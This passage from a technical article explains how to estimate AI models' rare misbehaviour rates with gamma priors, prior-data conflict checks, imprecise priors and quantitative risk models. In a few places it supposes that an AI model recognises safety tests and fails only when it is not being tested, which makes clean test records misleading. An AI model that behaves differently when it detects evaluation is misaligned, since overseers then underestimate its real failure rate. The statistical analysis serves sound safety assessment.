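Here ψ′ is the trigamma function, which most statistical software includes. For a model at 190 in the hypothetical pool of eight, the straight-line regression gives a spread of 1.09, which corresponds to a shape of about 1.26.

The other gamma parameter is β = α/*m*, where *m* is the forecast mean. A gamma prior acts like α imaginary failures in β imaginary replies, so β is its *equivalent exposure*. The analyst has to use the mean here, not the centre of the log forecast, which is lower. With a shape of 1.26, the mean is 1.56 times the centre.

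Suppose the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour has this spread and a mean of 20 failures per 100,000 replies. The prior is then worth 1.26/0.0002, or 6,300 replies. If the new model gives 20,000 replies without a failure, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1.26 + 0}{6{,}300 + 20{,}000} = 4.8 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

The model's own record already has 76% of the weight. The analyst can be 95% sure that the rate is below 13 per 100,000. Without a prior, the usual upper limit for 20,000 replies with no failures is 15 per 100,000, so the regression has hardly helped to rule out a high rate. If ten of the 20,000 replies had been failures, the estimate would be 43 per 100,000, close to the observed rate of 50.

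A prior that allows for curvature has a spread of 1.45 at the same capability, and a shape of 0.85. It carries only as much weight as 4,200 replies, and the new model's record of no failures lowers the estimate to 3.5 per 100,000. More doubt about the forecast leads to a lower estimate here, because a record with no failures lowers the estimate more when the prior is weaker.

The gamma form is an approximation. A log-normal prior with the same centre and spread, updated numerically, gives 5.0 per 100,000 after 20,000 clean replies, close to the gamma's 4.8. After a million clean replies, the log-normal gives 0.32 per 100,000 and the gamma gives 0.13. The gamma puts more probability on rates very close to zero, so it gives a more optimistic estimate for a model with a long clean record.

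These estimates assume that the new replies resemble ordinary use. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and never fails the ones it recognises, 20,000 test replies without a failure provide only as much evidence as 2,000 replies from ordinary use, and the estimate is 15 per 100,000 instead of 4.8. Replayed conversations are better evidence because models seldom take them for tests. If the regression used the new model's score on a safety test as a covariate, that test has already influenced the prior, so the analyst shouldn't count it again.

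### Rare failures

With a fixed spread, the equivalent exposure grows as the forecast rate falls:

| Forecast mean | Equivalent exposure (replies) | Share of the forecast left after 20,000 clean replies | After a million clean replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per 100,000 | 6,300 | 24% | 0.6% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 126,000 | 86% | 11% |
| 1 per 10 million | 12.6 million | 99.8% | 93% |

If a failure is expected once in 10 million replies, a million replies without a failure barely change the estimate and are weak evidence against a much higher rate. If the true rate were ten times the forecast, a million replies would still have a 37% chance of containing no failure, and the analyst would need about three million clean replies to rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The extrapolated prior therefore matters most for the rarest failures, where it is hardest to check, and these may include the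 most harmful ones.

The regression is also likely to be less accurate for rare failures. If each earlier model had 10 million replies and failed about once, Poisson noise alone would add a variance of roughly 1 to each log rate, so a spread of 1.09 would be too small. But even with a spread of 2, the prior would carry as much weight as 5.7 million replies, still more than a test of a million replies.

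### Checking the prior against the data

The formula always returns an estimate, even when the forecast and the new model's record conflict. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* reports that Ma and colleagues, who compiled the US industry averages for reactor components, advise analysts to check that the prior and a plant's own data are consistent before combining them.

In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) say that a prior conflicts with the data when it puts most of its probability on parameter values that make the observed data surprising. They check for this by comparing the data with the distribution expected under the prior. For a gamma prior and a Poisson count, that distribution is the negative binomial from the pump regression, with the forecast mean *m* in place of μ<sub>i</sub>.

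If the prior is worth 6,300 replies and *t* = 20,000, the expected number of failures is four. The chance of no failures is 17%, so the clean record is no cause for concern. The chance of 13 or more failures is 4.5%, and the chance of 30 or more is 0.05%. An analyst who saw 30 failures would get an estimate of 119 per 100,000, but should find out why the forecast was so far off before reporting it.

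Evans and Moshonov measure surprise by the total probability of all counts that are no more probable than the observed one. This works for the 30 failures but not when there are too few failures. For a million replies, the same prior predicts 200 failures on average and gives only a 0.17% chance of none. Yet their measure for zero failures is about 0.30, because it includes every count above about 240, each of which is no more probable than zero. It is safer to calculate two separate probabilities, one for a count as low as the observed one or lower, and one for a count as high or higher.

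In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020) offer another solution, which also suits complex models. They compare how far the data moved the analyst's beliefs with how far the prior predicted they would move. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the result for the million clean replies is about 0.01.

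When a check fails, the analyst should first question the model for the counts, as Evans and Moshonov recommend. Thirty failures might all come from one user repeating the same request, which would make them closer to one failure than to 30. An unexpectedly clean record might mean that the grader is broken or that the AI model recognised the tests. It makes sense to question the prior only after ruling out such problems with the counts. If the prior is at fault, either the new AI model is unusual for its covariates or the regression line has the wrong shape.

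More data can make a conflict between a faulty prior and the new model's results harmless. With 300 failures in 200,000 replies, the estimate is 146 per 100,000, close to the observed 150. Until enough data is available, the analyst can report the estimate with and without the prior. Switching to a standard "noninformative" prior can also produce large errors. In the comparison of nine methods on reactor components, Gribok and colleagues found that two such priors, applied to each plant's own data, had the largest errors.

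It is better to plan in advance for a conflict between the regression's prior and the new model's results, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose a new prior after seeing the data. The analyst could give 90% of the weight to the regression's prior and 10% to a much wider prior with the same mean, which carries only as much information as 1,000 replies. After 30 failures in 20,000 replies, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the wide prior to 62%, and the estimate is 134 per 100,000, compared with 119 from the regression's prior alone.

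### A range of priors

Some analysts think that choosing any single prior assumes too much knowledge. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use a set of priors and report the range of resulting estimates. Their introductory example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. The prior is a beta distribution whose two parameters can each be anything from 1 to 3. They give a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the estimated chance of heads, but the most extreme priors in the set give 0.29 and 0.43.

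HIP-LLM groups an AI model's tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. Subdomains in the same domain share a beta prior with an average success rate μ and a strength ν, measured in equivalent observations. The assessor gives intervals for the parameters behind μ and ν. For example, someone might believe that a model succeeds at 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. The method updates many of the priors that fit these intervals and records the lowest and highest results. It weights each subdomain by how often people use the model for it.

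HIP-LLM assesses each AI model separately, so it doesn't forecast a new model from earlier ones. But an analyst can apply the same idea to the regression's prior. Suppose that the forecast mean could be four times higher or lower than the regression says, and the shape could be anything from 0.85 to 1.26:

| Forecast mean | Range before testing | Test record | Range after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
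| 20 per 100,000 | 5 to 80 | 20,000 clean replies | 2.3 to 5.8 |
| 1 per 10 million | 0.25 to 4 | a million clean replies | 0.24 to 3.0 |

For the common failure, testing reduces the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from 16 to 2.5, so the choice of prior no longer matters much. For the rare failure, the highest estimate is still more than 12 times the lowest. Using a single prior would have given 0.93 per 10 million without showing how much that figure depends on the regression.

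The range reflects only the uncertainties the analyst included in the set of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran a simulation with a true success rate of 0.586, in which the assessor had the wrong mix of tasks. The median estimates from the different priors ranged only from 0.571 to 0.575, all below the true rate. The method also assumes that tasks are independent, which suits fresh chat sessions but not agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

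### Use in a risk model

The updated failure rate becomes an input to a model of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of the events that start a scenario, times the probability that the whole scenario then unfolds, times the resulting harm. Suppose an office assistant gives 10 million replies a year and leaks confidential data in 4.8 of every 100,000, or 480 replies a year. If a filter misses one leak in 100, and each missed leak costs $50,000, the expected loss is $240,000 a year.

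Murray and colleagues arrange such steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an event or state and the arrows show which events influence others. If every step must succeed, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the risk and repeats this many times. In the leak example, it would draw the failure rate from the updated gamma distribution. If only that rate were uncertain, the annual loss would have a 5% chance of exceeding about $660,000.

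One cause can affect several steps, as bad oil affected both backup pumps. For example, a filter built on the same AI model as the assistant may miss exactly the leaks that the assistant is prone to. Murray and colleagues handle shared causes by adding a common node that influences all the affected steps. One such cause is that tests can fail to reveal what an AI model can do, and they expect this to be the main source of uncertainty in every risk model that relies on those tests.

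Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with new evaluations, incidents and the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. With a gamma prior, the analyst only has to add the new failures and replies to the totals. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a more elaborate system that sets priors from ratings of an AI system's data, hardware and model, then updates them continually in use. Adding counts to the totals assumes a constant failure rate, so the analyst should give the old record less weight after a major change to the system prompt or tools.

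Murray and colleagues ask experts instead of using a regression on past failures, because they judge AI incident reports too scarce for statistics and not necessarily informative about new models. Each expert considers about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert assumes it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve and estimates, for instance, the chance that a criminal group using the model could write a certain kind of malware. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them. Connecting the results gives a curve from benchmark score to probability, which has the same role as *f* in the regression.

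Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine human experts estimated the inputs for one kind, and AI models simulating experts produced estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, much as a regression's prediction range widens outside the data it was fitted to. The simulated experts were more certain than the humans and predicted less total risk.

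A regression could replace only some of these judgements. It could estimate how often a new model will comply with a criminal's request, but not how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total risk when rare events cause most of the harm. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.
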